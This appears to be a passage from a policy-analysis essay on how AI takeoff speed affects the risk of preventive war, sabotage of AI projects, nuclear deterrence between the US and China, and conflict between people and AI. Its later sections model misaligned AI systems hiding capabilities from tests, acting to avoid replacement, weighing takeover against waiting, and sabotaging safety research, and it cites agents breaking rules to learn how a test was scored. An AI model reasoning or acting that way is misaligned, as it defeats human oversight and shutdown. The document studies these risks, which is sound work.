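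Some windows close because the two sides settle. Frendem and colleagues examine the rivalry in Central Asia between Russia and Britain, which feared for its hold on India. While Russia advanced slowly, Britain made limited concessions in 1873, 1885 and 1895. Around 1900, new Russian railways threatened to speed up the shift in power by letting Russia move huge numbers of troops towards India. British leaders began to see small concessions as useless and to consider either war or a general settlement. The two countries came close to war in October 1904, when a Russian fleet mistakenly fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea.

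Instead of fighting, Britain and Russia signed a convention in 1907 that covered Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran and restricted Russian railway building in the British sphere. Frendem and colleagues argue that this was not a coincidence, because a war and a large settlement both stop power from shifting, so a declining state considers both in the same circumstances. This could explain why statistical studies find only a weak link between rapid power shifts and war, since some rapid shifts lead to unusually ambitious agreements instead.

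The case gives some support to the idea of a dangerous middle speed. A faster shift pushed Britain towards a choice between war and settlement. Britain opened discussions in 1903 and signed a settlement four years later. In a two-year takeoff, states would face the same choice with half as long to negotiate.

Frendem and colleagues also identify a danger in slow shifts. The rising state has to pay for its weapons every year, and to keep the peace, its rival has to offer enough to make that spending worthwhile. If a war would cost as much as twenty years of arming, a rivalry that both sides expect to last thirty years could cost more than the war, even if power shifts very little each year. The two sides could avoid war by agreeing to stop arming, but they can have a motive to fight even when power shifts slowly.

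### What the record leaves out

Some of the most dangerous power shifts may be missing from the historical record because the threat of attack deterred states from starting them, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. The rapid shifts that did happen would then disproportionately be ones that rivals tolerated or failed to notice, which would make fast shifts look safer than they are.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. A state that expects a war has good reason to arm quickly, so a rapid shift may come before a war without causing it. Fogg acknowledges this problem but replies that the speed of a shift would still help to predict wars. That is true, but a government can't infer from it whether slowing the shift would prevent a war.

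Leaders' motives are also uncertain. Levy finds preventive reasoning in historians' accounts of many decisions for war, but leaders have an incentive to describe aggression as prevention, and they often have several reasons for attacking. Attackers may also misjudge their chances of winning. Lindley and a colleague found that the states that started major wars won 73 percent of them in the nineteenth century but only 33 percent after 1945. A model that assumes leaders correctly weigh an attack against waiting may therefore fail to explain many wars.

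Companies develop AI mainly to make money, so the threat of attack may deter them less than it deters a government with a weapons programme. Rivals might then face a rapid shift in power that a more cautious state would never have begun. In that case, the relatively peaceful record of past rapid shifts would be a poor guide to how rivals would react.

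## The United States and China: how nuclear weapons and sabotage change the result

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could destroy almost everything that either side hoped to gain or protect. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 did not face losses on that scale. In the bargaining model, large enough expected losses remove the motive for preventive war at every takeoff speed. But the two countries could also sabotage each other's AI projects, which is quick and involves small enough losses to tempt a government that would never start a war.

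### How much nuclear risk an attacker would accept

If China fired conventional missiles at American data centres, the fighting might stay conventional or turn nuclear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conventional war would destroy 5 percent of the stakes and a nuclear war would destroy all of them. If e is the chance that the war turns nuclear,

expected destruction = 0.05 + 0.95e

In the earlier worked example, the rising side's chance of victory goes from 50 to 95 percent, and bargaining fails if war would destroy a small enough share of the stakes. The same calculation gives the highest chance of nuclear war at which bargaining still fails:

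| Length of the power shift | If the first strike can land at the start | If the first strike lands after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 27% | The strike comes too late |
| 1 year | 25% | 12% |
| 2 years | 22% | 17% |
| 5 years | 15% | 13% |
| 8 years | 7% | 6% |

If leaders think a war would have more than about a 27 percent chance of turning nuclear, some bargain would suit both sides at every takeoff speed. If they put that chance at 15 percent and need six months to strike, war is unavoidable when power shifts over two years, but not when it shifts over one year or five. So a middle speed can still be the most dangerous despite nuclear deterrence, but only if leaders think they could probably keep the war conventional.

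The result changes if Chinese leaders expect a dominant United States to remove them from power. Peace would then be worth nothing to them after the shift, and they would rather fight at the start if

0.5 × (1 − expected destruction) > 1 − 0.95^T

where T is the length of the shift in years and the right-hand side is the value of good terms until it ends. In a two-year shift, this holds even if the chance of nuclear war is almost 80 percent. Real leaders would probably not accept such odds, since they might not survive a nuclear war themselves. Still, fear of losing everything could overcome a great deal of caution. What normally protects the Chinese government from an American attempt to overthrow it is its nuclear arsenal, so a lot depends on whether its leaders expect that arsenal to remain useful after a takeoff.

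### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon argues that AI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He thinks nuclear weapons changed world politics because a country can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. An AI boom that made the American economy many times larger than China's would not make China safe to invade either.

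Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. If he is right, the 45-point shift in the worked example is much too large for a dispute over China's survival, and the United States could gain an enormous lead in AI and still be unable to force China to give up anything vital.

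The leading country could escape this position only by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stopping nearly all of them afterwards. Fearon doubts that AI could do either reliably.

A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate the chance of success well. The defender could also add decoys or move submarines to places enemy forces cannot reach. Fearon repeats a suggestion that China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai. A cyberattack on the defender's command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could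 guard against a cyberattack by disconnecting that system from outside networks.

Missile defence looks even harder. A country can build missiles that change course unpredictably and add cheap decoys to overwhelm the defender's sensors. Even if a country built a perfect missile shield, its rivals could smuggle small nuclear devices across its border or send them into its harbours on underwater drones. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

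Other analysts, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, worry that AI could track submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh think a superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods, in which case asking whether it could disarm a nuclear state would be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, we cannot discuss policy sensibly, and he prefers to ask what it could not do. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Their example is biological weapons, which turned out to be a real danger even though people once knew nothing of viruses.

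Fearon has the better case for the early part of a takeoff. His countermeasures mostly use existing technology, and an attacker has to defeat all of them at once. Delaney thinks one of the more exotic attacks, in which tiny drones set off explosions to block missile launchers, would probably leave dozens of warheads available for retaliation. Predictions about the end of a takeoff are much less certain, because neither side has any experience of a superintelligence.

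China could also attack because it wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, the defence analyst Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI and what it will bring matter more for stability than the facts do. Brundage also argues that a state may feel compelled to strike on incomplete information if it thinks its rival could soon neutralise its deterrent.

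### Temporary windows in a fast takeoff

A deterrent that a country can repair may still be vulnerable for a while. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept this in the case of a very fast takeoff, and Fearon's argument also allows for it. He says his main conclusions don't depend critically on how soon superintelligence arrives, but that a shorter timeline could cause more panic and that time to adapt would help a defender.

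Suppose China needs 18 months from the first warning to build decoys and hide its launchers better. If American AI can track the existing launchers three years after that warning, China will be ready. If the AI can do this after only six months, China will be exposed for a year. A takeoff lasting decades would probably contain few such periods of exposure, because each new method of attack would arrive slowly enough for the defender to respond.

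Even in a fast takeoff, the United States might never get a chance to disarm China if it also has to build sensors and missiles. Pimpale estimates that disarming a nuclear rival would take two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, which would give China time to finish its 18-month programme. But American leaders would know that they were going to lose their advantage, and Chinese leaders would know that the Americans knew this.

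Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike would be unlikely even then, because few leaders would find the possible gains worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. If such crises start at a rate of 5 percent a year, there is about a 5 percent chance that one would start during a one-year window. It would not always lead to war, but the takeoff would have made it much more dangerous.

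A very fast takeoff could therefore be too quick for China to launch a preventive war, but China's arsenal could still be exposed to the United States for months afterwards. The risk of conflict would then fall less at high speeds than it would if only the response lag mattered.

### Why sabotage is more tempting than war

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies mostly on attacks much smaller than war, such as corrupting a training run or damaging a data centre. The prospect of such attacks should deter every country from trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would have a motive to intervene even if the leading country could not control its AI, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everyone.

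A simple calculation shows why sabotage might begin when war would not. An attack is worthwhile for the declining side if

s × S > c + e × L

where s is the chance that the attack stops the power shift, S is the share of the stakes the shift would cost, c is the direct cost of attacking, e is the chance of nuclear war and L is the loss if it happens. Suppose the declining side now holds half of the stakes and would lose all of that in a nuclear war, so L is 0.5. The other numbers in this table are also invented:

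| Attack | Chance of success | Direct cost | Chance of nuclear war | Smallest power shift worth attacking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% of the stakes |
| Deniable physical sabotage | 40% | 1% | 4% | 8% of the stakes |
| Missile strikes | 80% | 5% | 40% | 31% of the stakes |

If a slow takeoff would make China lose 10 percent of the stakes, that loss would justify sabotage but not missile strikes. Sabotage can also be quick enough to interrupt takeoffs that are too fast for war to stop, so it extends the range of dangerous speeds in both directions.

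Mueller points out that an attack is hard to deter when the attacker has little to lose by trying. Defenders usually deter attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, but this works only if a failed attempt hurts the attacker. If a cyberattack meant giving up 0.1 percent of the stakes, carried no risk of escalation and could prevent a 45 percent loss, it would be worth trying with a 1 in 400 chance of success. The other way to deter an attack is to threaten retaliation, which requires the victim to know who was responsible. There would be little doubt about who launched a missile strike, but it might be unclear whether anyone had caused a fire at a data centre, or who.

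Even a small risk of escalation adds up if sabotage becomes routine. Suppose each round of sabotage delays the leader by six months and has a 4 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. The total risk is about 15 percent for four rounds over two years, and about 56 percent for twenty rounds over ten years. A long contest of sabotage could therefore be more dangerous than a short one. But a slow takeoff gives China less reason to keep attacking, and after a few rounds each country might know better what the other would tolerate.

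Some attacks would be hard to classify as either sabotage or war. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage enough electronics to set AI back by years, and that the United States probably couldn't intercept every missile. At the other extreme, China might merely claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. If American commanders couldn't rule this out, they might not trust the model with important military work.

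### Whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND assessment of the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that neither country is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Each would watch the other with what the researchers call "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could set off an attack. Mazarr later restated this and their other objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

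They also think MAIM creates the opposite incentive to Cold War nuclear deterrence. Deterrence was fairly stable because each superpower could still retaliate after being hit, so neither gained much by striking first. Under MAIM, a country has to strike before its rival's project succeeds. That resembles the first-strike advantage in Fearon's bargaining model, which makes peace harder to keep.

They also object that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack, so MAIM would fail if the takeoff were fast enough. If Chinese leaders foresaw this, they could give up on sabotage or begin it much earlier, when they had less evidence of danger. In a slower takeoff, they would have time to issue a warning, carry out a small attack and negotiate. MAIM is most likely to work when the takeoff takes months or years, which is also when a power shift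 is most likely to provoke an attack. At this middle speed, there could be a lot of sabotage but little war.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they cite Wildeford and Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in support. In his later review, Delaney writes that the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs in small steps, so that no single step would seem worth a fight.

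In his review, Delaney draws on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja to list two answers to the problem of unclear red lines. The first is that an unclear threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. The second is that an attacker can begin with minor sabotage to show its rival where the limit is before either side does anything worse. Both answers need time. In a two-week takeoff, China could hardly escalate gradually from small cyberattacks, and if the United States missed a signal, China might not have time to send another.

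Mazarr expects that such a takeoff will never happen. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and reach some fields long before others, so no single moment will give one country complete dominance. As a result, he expects less pressure for preventive war and more danger from accidents and from criminals or terrorists with powerful AI. According to most accounts he has seen, Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual, though he admits that a sudden threshold could change their minds. His argument supports the claim that slow takeoffs are safer than faster ones, but gives no reason to think that the very fastest are safe.

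Mazarr wants the two countries, instead of making threats, to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make those projects harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defences against new AI weapons. The strategy is meant to work however AI develops, without slowing that development. In the table above, if defences cut the chance of successful physical sabotage from 40 to 10 percent, the smallest power shift that would make an attack worthwhile rises from 8 to 30 percent of the stakes.

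People who want MAIM to work need almost the opposite policy. Delaney suggests they should favour remote data centres, which a rival can sabotage with less loss of life, and not want the tightest possible cybersecurity. A country that starts to protect its data centres may also create a new window for sabotage before the work is finished. If China expected American data centres to be too well protected to sabotage in two years, it would have a reason to act now, much as Israel bombed Iraq's reactor before it contained fuel.

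### Delaney's estimates

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three premises. Two are the estimates given earlier: about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment, and about 60 percent that its attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war, which he also puts at about 60 percent. Multiplied together,

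0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

This 25 percent is his estimate of the chance that MAIM works as a description of events, with threats or attacks slowing AI by six months or more. It is not an estimate of the chance of war. War is more likely when the first two premises hold and the third fails:

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 0.17

In that 17 percent of cases, China has done serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. Not all of these cases would end in war, since the United States might move its research into hardened underground sites and continue. War could also start when the third premise holds, if fighting broke out before the United States backed down.

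Delaney sees good reasons on both sides of the third premise. The American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, and China might make it easier for the United States to back down by agreeing to slow its own research too. But American leaders might not want to look weak, and they might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

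The premises also depend on each other, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If China expects the United States to fight back, it is less likely to attack. If the United States expects China to attack, it may race in secret or not at all.

Delaney doesn't vary the estimates by takeoff speed. If a slow takeoff halved the first probability to 35 percent and changed nothing else, the chance of a confrontation in which the United States refused to back down would fall from 17 to about 8 percent. A very fast takeoff could also lower the estimates, but how much would depend on how well China anticipated it.

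Mueller, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, gives two further reasons why China might not attack even if it saw the takeoff coming. Chinese leaders might be happy for American companies to do the expensive work first because they believe China would be better at using the results. They would then want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AI that a private company had built.

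### RAND's study of preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most systematic study of the question. This working paper, which led to the RAND study on preventive attack discussed earlier, lists variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to three scenarios of how AI could lead to one. Clark quotes the four variables from the final version. The right-hand column of this table adds the probable effect of a faster takeoff on each, which is an inference, not a finding of the study.

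| Variable | Probable effect of a faster takeoff |
|---|---|
| The power shift that leaders expect | Larger and sooner, which gives more reason to attack |
| How well preventive action would work | Less time to prepare, which gives less reason to attack |
| What preventive action would cost | Little change, since the rival has nuclear weapons at any speed |
| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | Less time for reassurance, which gives more reason to attack |

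Risk could decline at high speeds only because an attack becomes less likely to succeed, and that effect would have to outweigh the two that raise risk. RAND's researchers treat speed mainly as something leaders expect. They think an attack is most likely when leaders believe that change will be rapid, that human-level AI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that the first country's lead will last. Clark explains that the risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind can still hope to catch up. This suggests that risk rises with expected speed, but none of this work tested whether risk falls again when the takeoff is too fast for anyone to respond.

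Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely overall. Their finding that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one is relative, so it would hold whether the chances were 2 percent and 1 percent or 0.2 percent and 0.1 percent.

The difference has some plausible explanations. A country that already has the technology knows it is real, while a country that wants to stop a rival has to act on a forecast. The country with the monopoly may also have better weapons and better defenses against retaliation. A takeoff of a year or two, with China several months behind, could give the United States a monopoly that it expected to lose soon. So could a takeoff of a few weeks followed by a plateau.

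Uncertainty about AI makes these judgements less secure. The abstract of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence"), reposted by an Argentine engineering faculty, points out that leaders who don't know what AI will bring might feel more pressure to act, but might also hesitate to take a great risk over a danger they cannot measure. A longer takeoff would probably reduce this uncertainty, calming leaders who had overestimated the danger and alarming those who had underestimated it.

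### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more pessimistic about this rivalry. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. These same assumptions give China a strong reason to stop the United States from getting there first, so a race would be likely to cause a war between great powers. They add that a race would also raise the risk of losing control of AI and endanger liberal democracy.

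The argument is strong against the view that the United States can race for total dominance while China does nothing to stop it. Rendall and colleagues make a similar criticism of Aschenbrenner, who seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war and then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is less persuasive if the two governments disagree about whether superintelligence would be decisive. If American leaders thought it would be but Chinese leaders did not, China would have no reason to attack. The race could also succeed if the takeoff was too quick for China to stop. Neither of Katzke and Futerman's assumptions concerns speed, so their argument implies that China would have a motive for war at any speed, but it doesn't show that China could act in time.

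Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the likelihood of war and Katzke and Futerman's warning conflict less than they seem to, because the estimate takes into account all the doubts that real leaders have, while the warning concerns what would follow if those doubts disappeared. Rendall and colleagues fall between the two. They doubt that either country would normally go to war over a rival's research, and they note that sabotage might not work. But they suggest that a visible intelligence explosion could overcome such caution, citing the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a change in the balance of power.

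### What simple games add

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes the growing danger of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

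The finding about repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps rivals cooperate by letting each punish the other later. A takeoff may weaken that threat if it leaves one side unable to punish the other. Takeoff speed is not among the factors Root adds, but a textbook version of the game shows how it could matter.

Suppose each country earns 3 a year if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, and a country that sabotages a restrained rival earns 5. Breaking a truce gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year, because the rival retaliates from then on. Restraint therefore pays only if next year's earnings count at least half as much as this year's. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a takeoff that could end at any time, this requires

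0.95 × exp(−1/L) ≥ 0.5

where L is the expected length of the takeoff in years, and the exponential term is the chance that it is still going on a year later. The truce holds only if the countries expect the takeoff to last at least about 19 months. If they could detect sabotage and retaliate within a month instead of a year, a truce could hold in a takeoff with an expected length of only about six weeks.

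A quick response has two opposite effects on the danger of a middle-speed takeoff. It makes a preventive attack possible in a shorter takeoff, but it also makes a truce easier to enforce. In a chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly because its civilian and military uses look so similar. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example with watermarks or special hardware. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if only members got access to certain government contracts and markets. The cartel might help detect violations sooner, but it would probably take years to set up.

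### Taiwan

AI could be used in a war over Taiwan even if it did not cause the war. China claims the island, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although the United States could reduce this danger by dispersing and hiding its missiles.

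Once the two countries were fighting, many of the reasons not to attack AI projects would disappear. Delaney observes that attacks on American data centres would then seem much less outlandish. Iran has already treated data centres as military targets, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. American leaders could likewise decide to destroy Chinese data centres during a war that had begun over something else.

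Conflict could start this way without a plan for preventive war and with very little response lag, because the forces would already be in action. A crisis over Taiwan, like other crises, is more likely to begin during a long takeoff than a short one. But if a crisis was already under way when a fast takeoff began, both governments would have to interpret sudden progress in AI while their forces were on alert.

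## Companies and AI systems as the parties to a conflict

Two companies in the same country can sign a contract, and a court can hold the stronger one to a promise it made when it was weaker. This largely removes the commitment problem that can drive states to preventive war. Companies also have no armies, and managers who bombed a rival's data centre would go to prison. A company that expected a competitor to gain a permanent lead would be more likely to steal its model, sabotage a training run, sue it, or lobby for rules that slow it down.

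Few documented cases have a clear motive. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the break-in as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The case is therefore weak evidence about how companies treat competitors. But an outsider might have thought that one AI company was attacking another, which suggests that a company could be blamed for an attack it never ordered.

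Courts can enforce bargains only while the state is stronger than the companies. If a company came close to a decisive strategic advantage, it could promise to keep obeying the law, but soon nobody might be able to enforce that promise. A government that saw this coming would have reason to act early, for example by cutting off the company's electricity, seizing its chips or putting officials in charge. Control of chips could matter so much because, in the model Mohseni (2026) presents in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, bargaining power belongs to whoever controls something that the AI needs and cannot get elsewhere. The model is about people and AI systems, but he notes that if AI remains a tool, whoever controls it takes its place as the other party.

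The government would probably respond faster than a foreign rival would, since its officials can enter the company's offices. But if it needs three months to notice the danger, obtain legal authority and act, a takeoff of a few weeks would end before it could intervene. In a takeoff of a year or two, the government could act in time, but the company might expect this and hide its progress, go to court or move its models abroad. A takeoff lasting decades would let lawmakers write rules in advance, although by then the economy might depend so heavily on the company that no government would dare to shut it down.

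None of these disputes is likely to become violent unless AI gives the company a way to resist force. The greater danger may come from abroad. If a government nationalised its leading AI company, a foreign rival might see the takeover as a bid for dominance and have more reason to attack. This is conjecture, since no government has yet nationalised one.

### Goldstein's case for war between people and AI

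Courts are of little use when one party is an AI system they cannot punish. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to this case. It considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can anticipate how people will respond to them, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

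War, as opposed to a quick takeover, is therefore a danger mainly in the middle range of AI power. If AI spent a third of the takeoff in that range, it would be there for about five days in a two-week takeoff, one year in a three-year takeoff and ten years in a thirty-year takeoff. A very fast takeoff might make war less likely only because people would lose before they could fight. Goldstein thinks the middle range is wide, but a reader commenting on an online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* disagreed. If the range is narrow, war between people and AI would be possible only briefly at most takeoff speeds.

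Within this range, the two sides might disagree about who would win. Goldstein gives several reasons why AI power is hard to measure:

- A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war.
- The fighting might be over information and control of the internet, where there is little military experience to draw on.
- Biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to a machine.
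- People understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly outside the conditions in which developers trained them.

Uncertainty alone doesn't cause a war, because both sides might be equally unsure. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about their chances because they may analyse evidence differently, both have reason to bluff, and many people will assume that AI can never be more than an obedient servant. If war would destroy 20 percent of the stakes, no bargain can satisfy both sides when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. So people who are certain of victory couldn't reach a bargain with an AI system that gives itself more than a 25 percent chance.

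Power shifts are the other main danger. Goldstein expects AI to grow stronger as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and as AI systems improve themselves. He argues that faster shifts make war more likely, applying Levy's two reasons by analogy, since Levy was writing about states. Goldstein also cites a later paper by Fearon for the view that gradual shifts leave more room for bargaining than sudden ones. If so, a smooth six-month takeoff might be safer than a five-year takeoff with one enormous jump, though Krainin's result on persistent shifts suggests that gradual change can cause war too.

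Some obvious compromises between people and an AI system would shift power between them. The system would become slightly stronger if people let it improve itself a little, and weaker if it accepted an off switch. Either concession could leave the side that made it less able to defend the rest of the agreement.

Goldstein also fears that a war between people and AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect boundaries that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. In his numerical example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks its enemy is more than 50 percent likely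 to do the same. The difficulty of limiting a war affects how much damage the war does more than how likely it is to start. It would matter at any takeoff speed, but a longer takeoff gives both sides more time to establish limits.

Other readers of the introduction objected that neither humanity nor AI is a single party, and that AI may be no more open to negotiation than a hurricane. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI system, or several acting together, powerful enough to compete with states. He has also said he expects governments to take over the most powerful AI companies at some point, which would make the human side somewhat more united. But one side might include both people and AI systems. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI sending its code to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. A conflict with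 an AI system could then turn into a war between states.

### When people would gain by acting early

Mohseni asks how long people could get a good bargain from an AI that doesn't care about them. The answer depends on how much the AI needs them. Suppose people need 30 percent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI could produce 60 percent of its output without them, their cooperation would add up to 40 percent, so the AI could give them the 30 percent and still come out ahead. If it could produce 80 percent without them, their cooperation would add only 20 percent, and people would also need to be able to destroy more than 10 percent of its potential output. Making the AI ten times as capable would not change the share of its output that depends on people. But if people could still do only the same amount of damage, a loss that was once 10 percent of the AI's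 potential output would now be 1 percent.

This matters for takeoff speed because AI software might improve in weeks while still depending on people to run power stations and make chips. The shift in power between people and AI could then last much longer than the takeoff. People would keep some bargaining power until robots could do this work.

In Mohseni's model, people also have one chance to halt AI before it becomes more capable and independent. They halt it if they expect a worse bargain later, which is most likely when they expect the AI to become very independent. Halting can leave both sides worse off than a fair agreement would, and an AI could avoid this if it could bind itself to such an agreement. Mohseni thinks people should build ways to bind AI while they still have bargaining power, because a much more capable AI might evade any enforcement. A fast takeoff leaves less time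 to build them.

People also need to know when to halt. If they would halt any highly capable system they recognised, such a system would have a reason to hide its ability, even if it were well aligned with human interests. In Mohseni's model, if highly capable systems are not too common and tests catch the deception 60 percent of the time, a system benefits from hiding whenever it loses less by hiding than 40 percent of what it gains by continuing. Hidden ability lengthens the human response lag, so people might miss their chance to act even in a takeoff of several months.

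### When an AI system would wait

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI system deciding whether to seize power. The system earns the same reward at each step until people shut it down, which they may do at any step. If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per step and the system values each step 99 percent as much as the one before, its future is worth about 50 steps of reward if it cooperates and 99 if it takes over, before subtracting its losses from the takeover. It therefore seizes power if those losses are less than about 49 steps of reward. Saklakov concludes that peace is unstable whenever the system would do at least as well by trying to seize power, because people who understood this would shut it down first.

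The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the chance of shutdown never changes. The system therefore acts at once or not at all, so the model cannot show how takeoff speed affects the system's choice. In a real takeoff, a system that expected to grow stronger would have a reason to wait, while one that expected its developers to replace it would have less time to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a self-preserving AI that knows a new version will replace it might act urgently even if it isn't sure its plan will work.

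A simple calculation with invented numbers combines these two expectations. Suppose a system's chance of a successful takeover grows by a fixed percentage each month, and each month there is some chance that its developers replace it with a system that doesn't share its goals.

| Situation | Monthly growth in its chance of success | Monthly chance of replacement | Value of waiting a month, if acting now is worth 1 |
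|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement is unlikely | 12% | 5% | 1.06 |
| The same, twice as fast | 24% | 10% | 1.12 |
| Replacement is likely | 12% | 15% | 0.95 |
| The same, twice as fast | 24% | 30% | 0.87 |

A faster takeoff strengthens whichever motive was already stronger in an AI system, to wait or to act. Takeoff speed therefore matters less than whether one system keeps improving or developers keep replacing it. Developers now make much of their progress by training new models, which suggests the lower rows may be closer to present conditions. But if each new model shared its predecessor's goals, the predecessor would lose little by being replaced.

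A system that would lose too much by waiting has options other than attacking. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers misaligned AI systems with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system could hope that its successor shares its goals, or try to give its successor those goals. Redwood Research thinks neither option is very promising. The developers failed to give the system the goals they wanted, and the system might fail in the same way with its successor, especially since it would have to work in secret.

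A misaligned AI system might do better to make a deal with people. For example, it could reveal its misalignment and stop sabotaging safety research in return for money that trustees would spend on its behalf. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of a successful takeover, and people promise it 5 percent of what the takeover would bring. It should prefer the deal if it thinks they are more than 20 percent likely to keep their promise. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, as saying that AI systems need only act as though they can make deals, whether or not they have feelings. That partly answers the comparison with a hurricane, though nobody has shown that a powerful AI system would keep a bargain it could safely break.

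Trust is the main obstacle for the AI too. Redwood Research expects people to hold back most of the payment until society has stabilised and they can check that the system kept its side of the deal. In a thirty-year takeoff, the system might have to trust people for decades. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. Such deals would also suit a takeoff of a year or two, but a two-week takeoff would leave time only for deals that people had already prepared.

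None of this work measures how takeoff speed affects the risk of war between people and AI. Goldstein argues that faster shifts are more dangerous, while under the argument about replacement, rapid turnover could encourage either an attack or a deal.

### Whether AI systems could make promises that states cannot

Wars might also break out between AI systems. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask when technical research could reduce this danger. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the same series, Clifton explains why even very capable systems might fight wars that both would rather avoid. Fearon gave two explanations, secrets and the commitment problem, and Clifton adds a third, demands that cannot both be met.

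AI systems may be better than states at proving their intentions and at binding themselves to agreements. A system could let its rival inspect a copy of it to see how it would behave. Two systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If the rising side in the earlier worked example were an AI that could bind itself to keep sharing the benefits equally, the declining side would have no reason to fight a preventive war, whether the shift in power took a week or thirty years.

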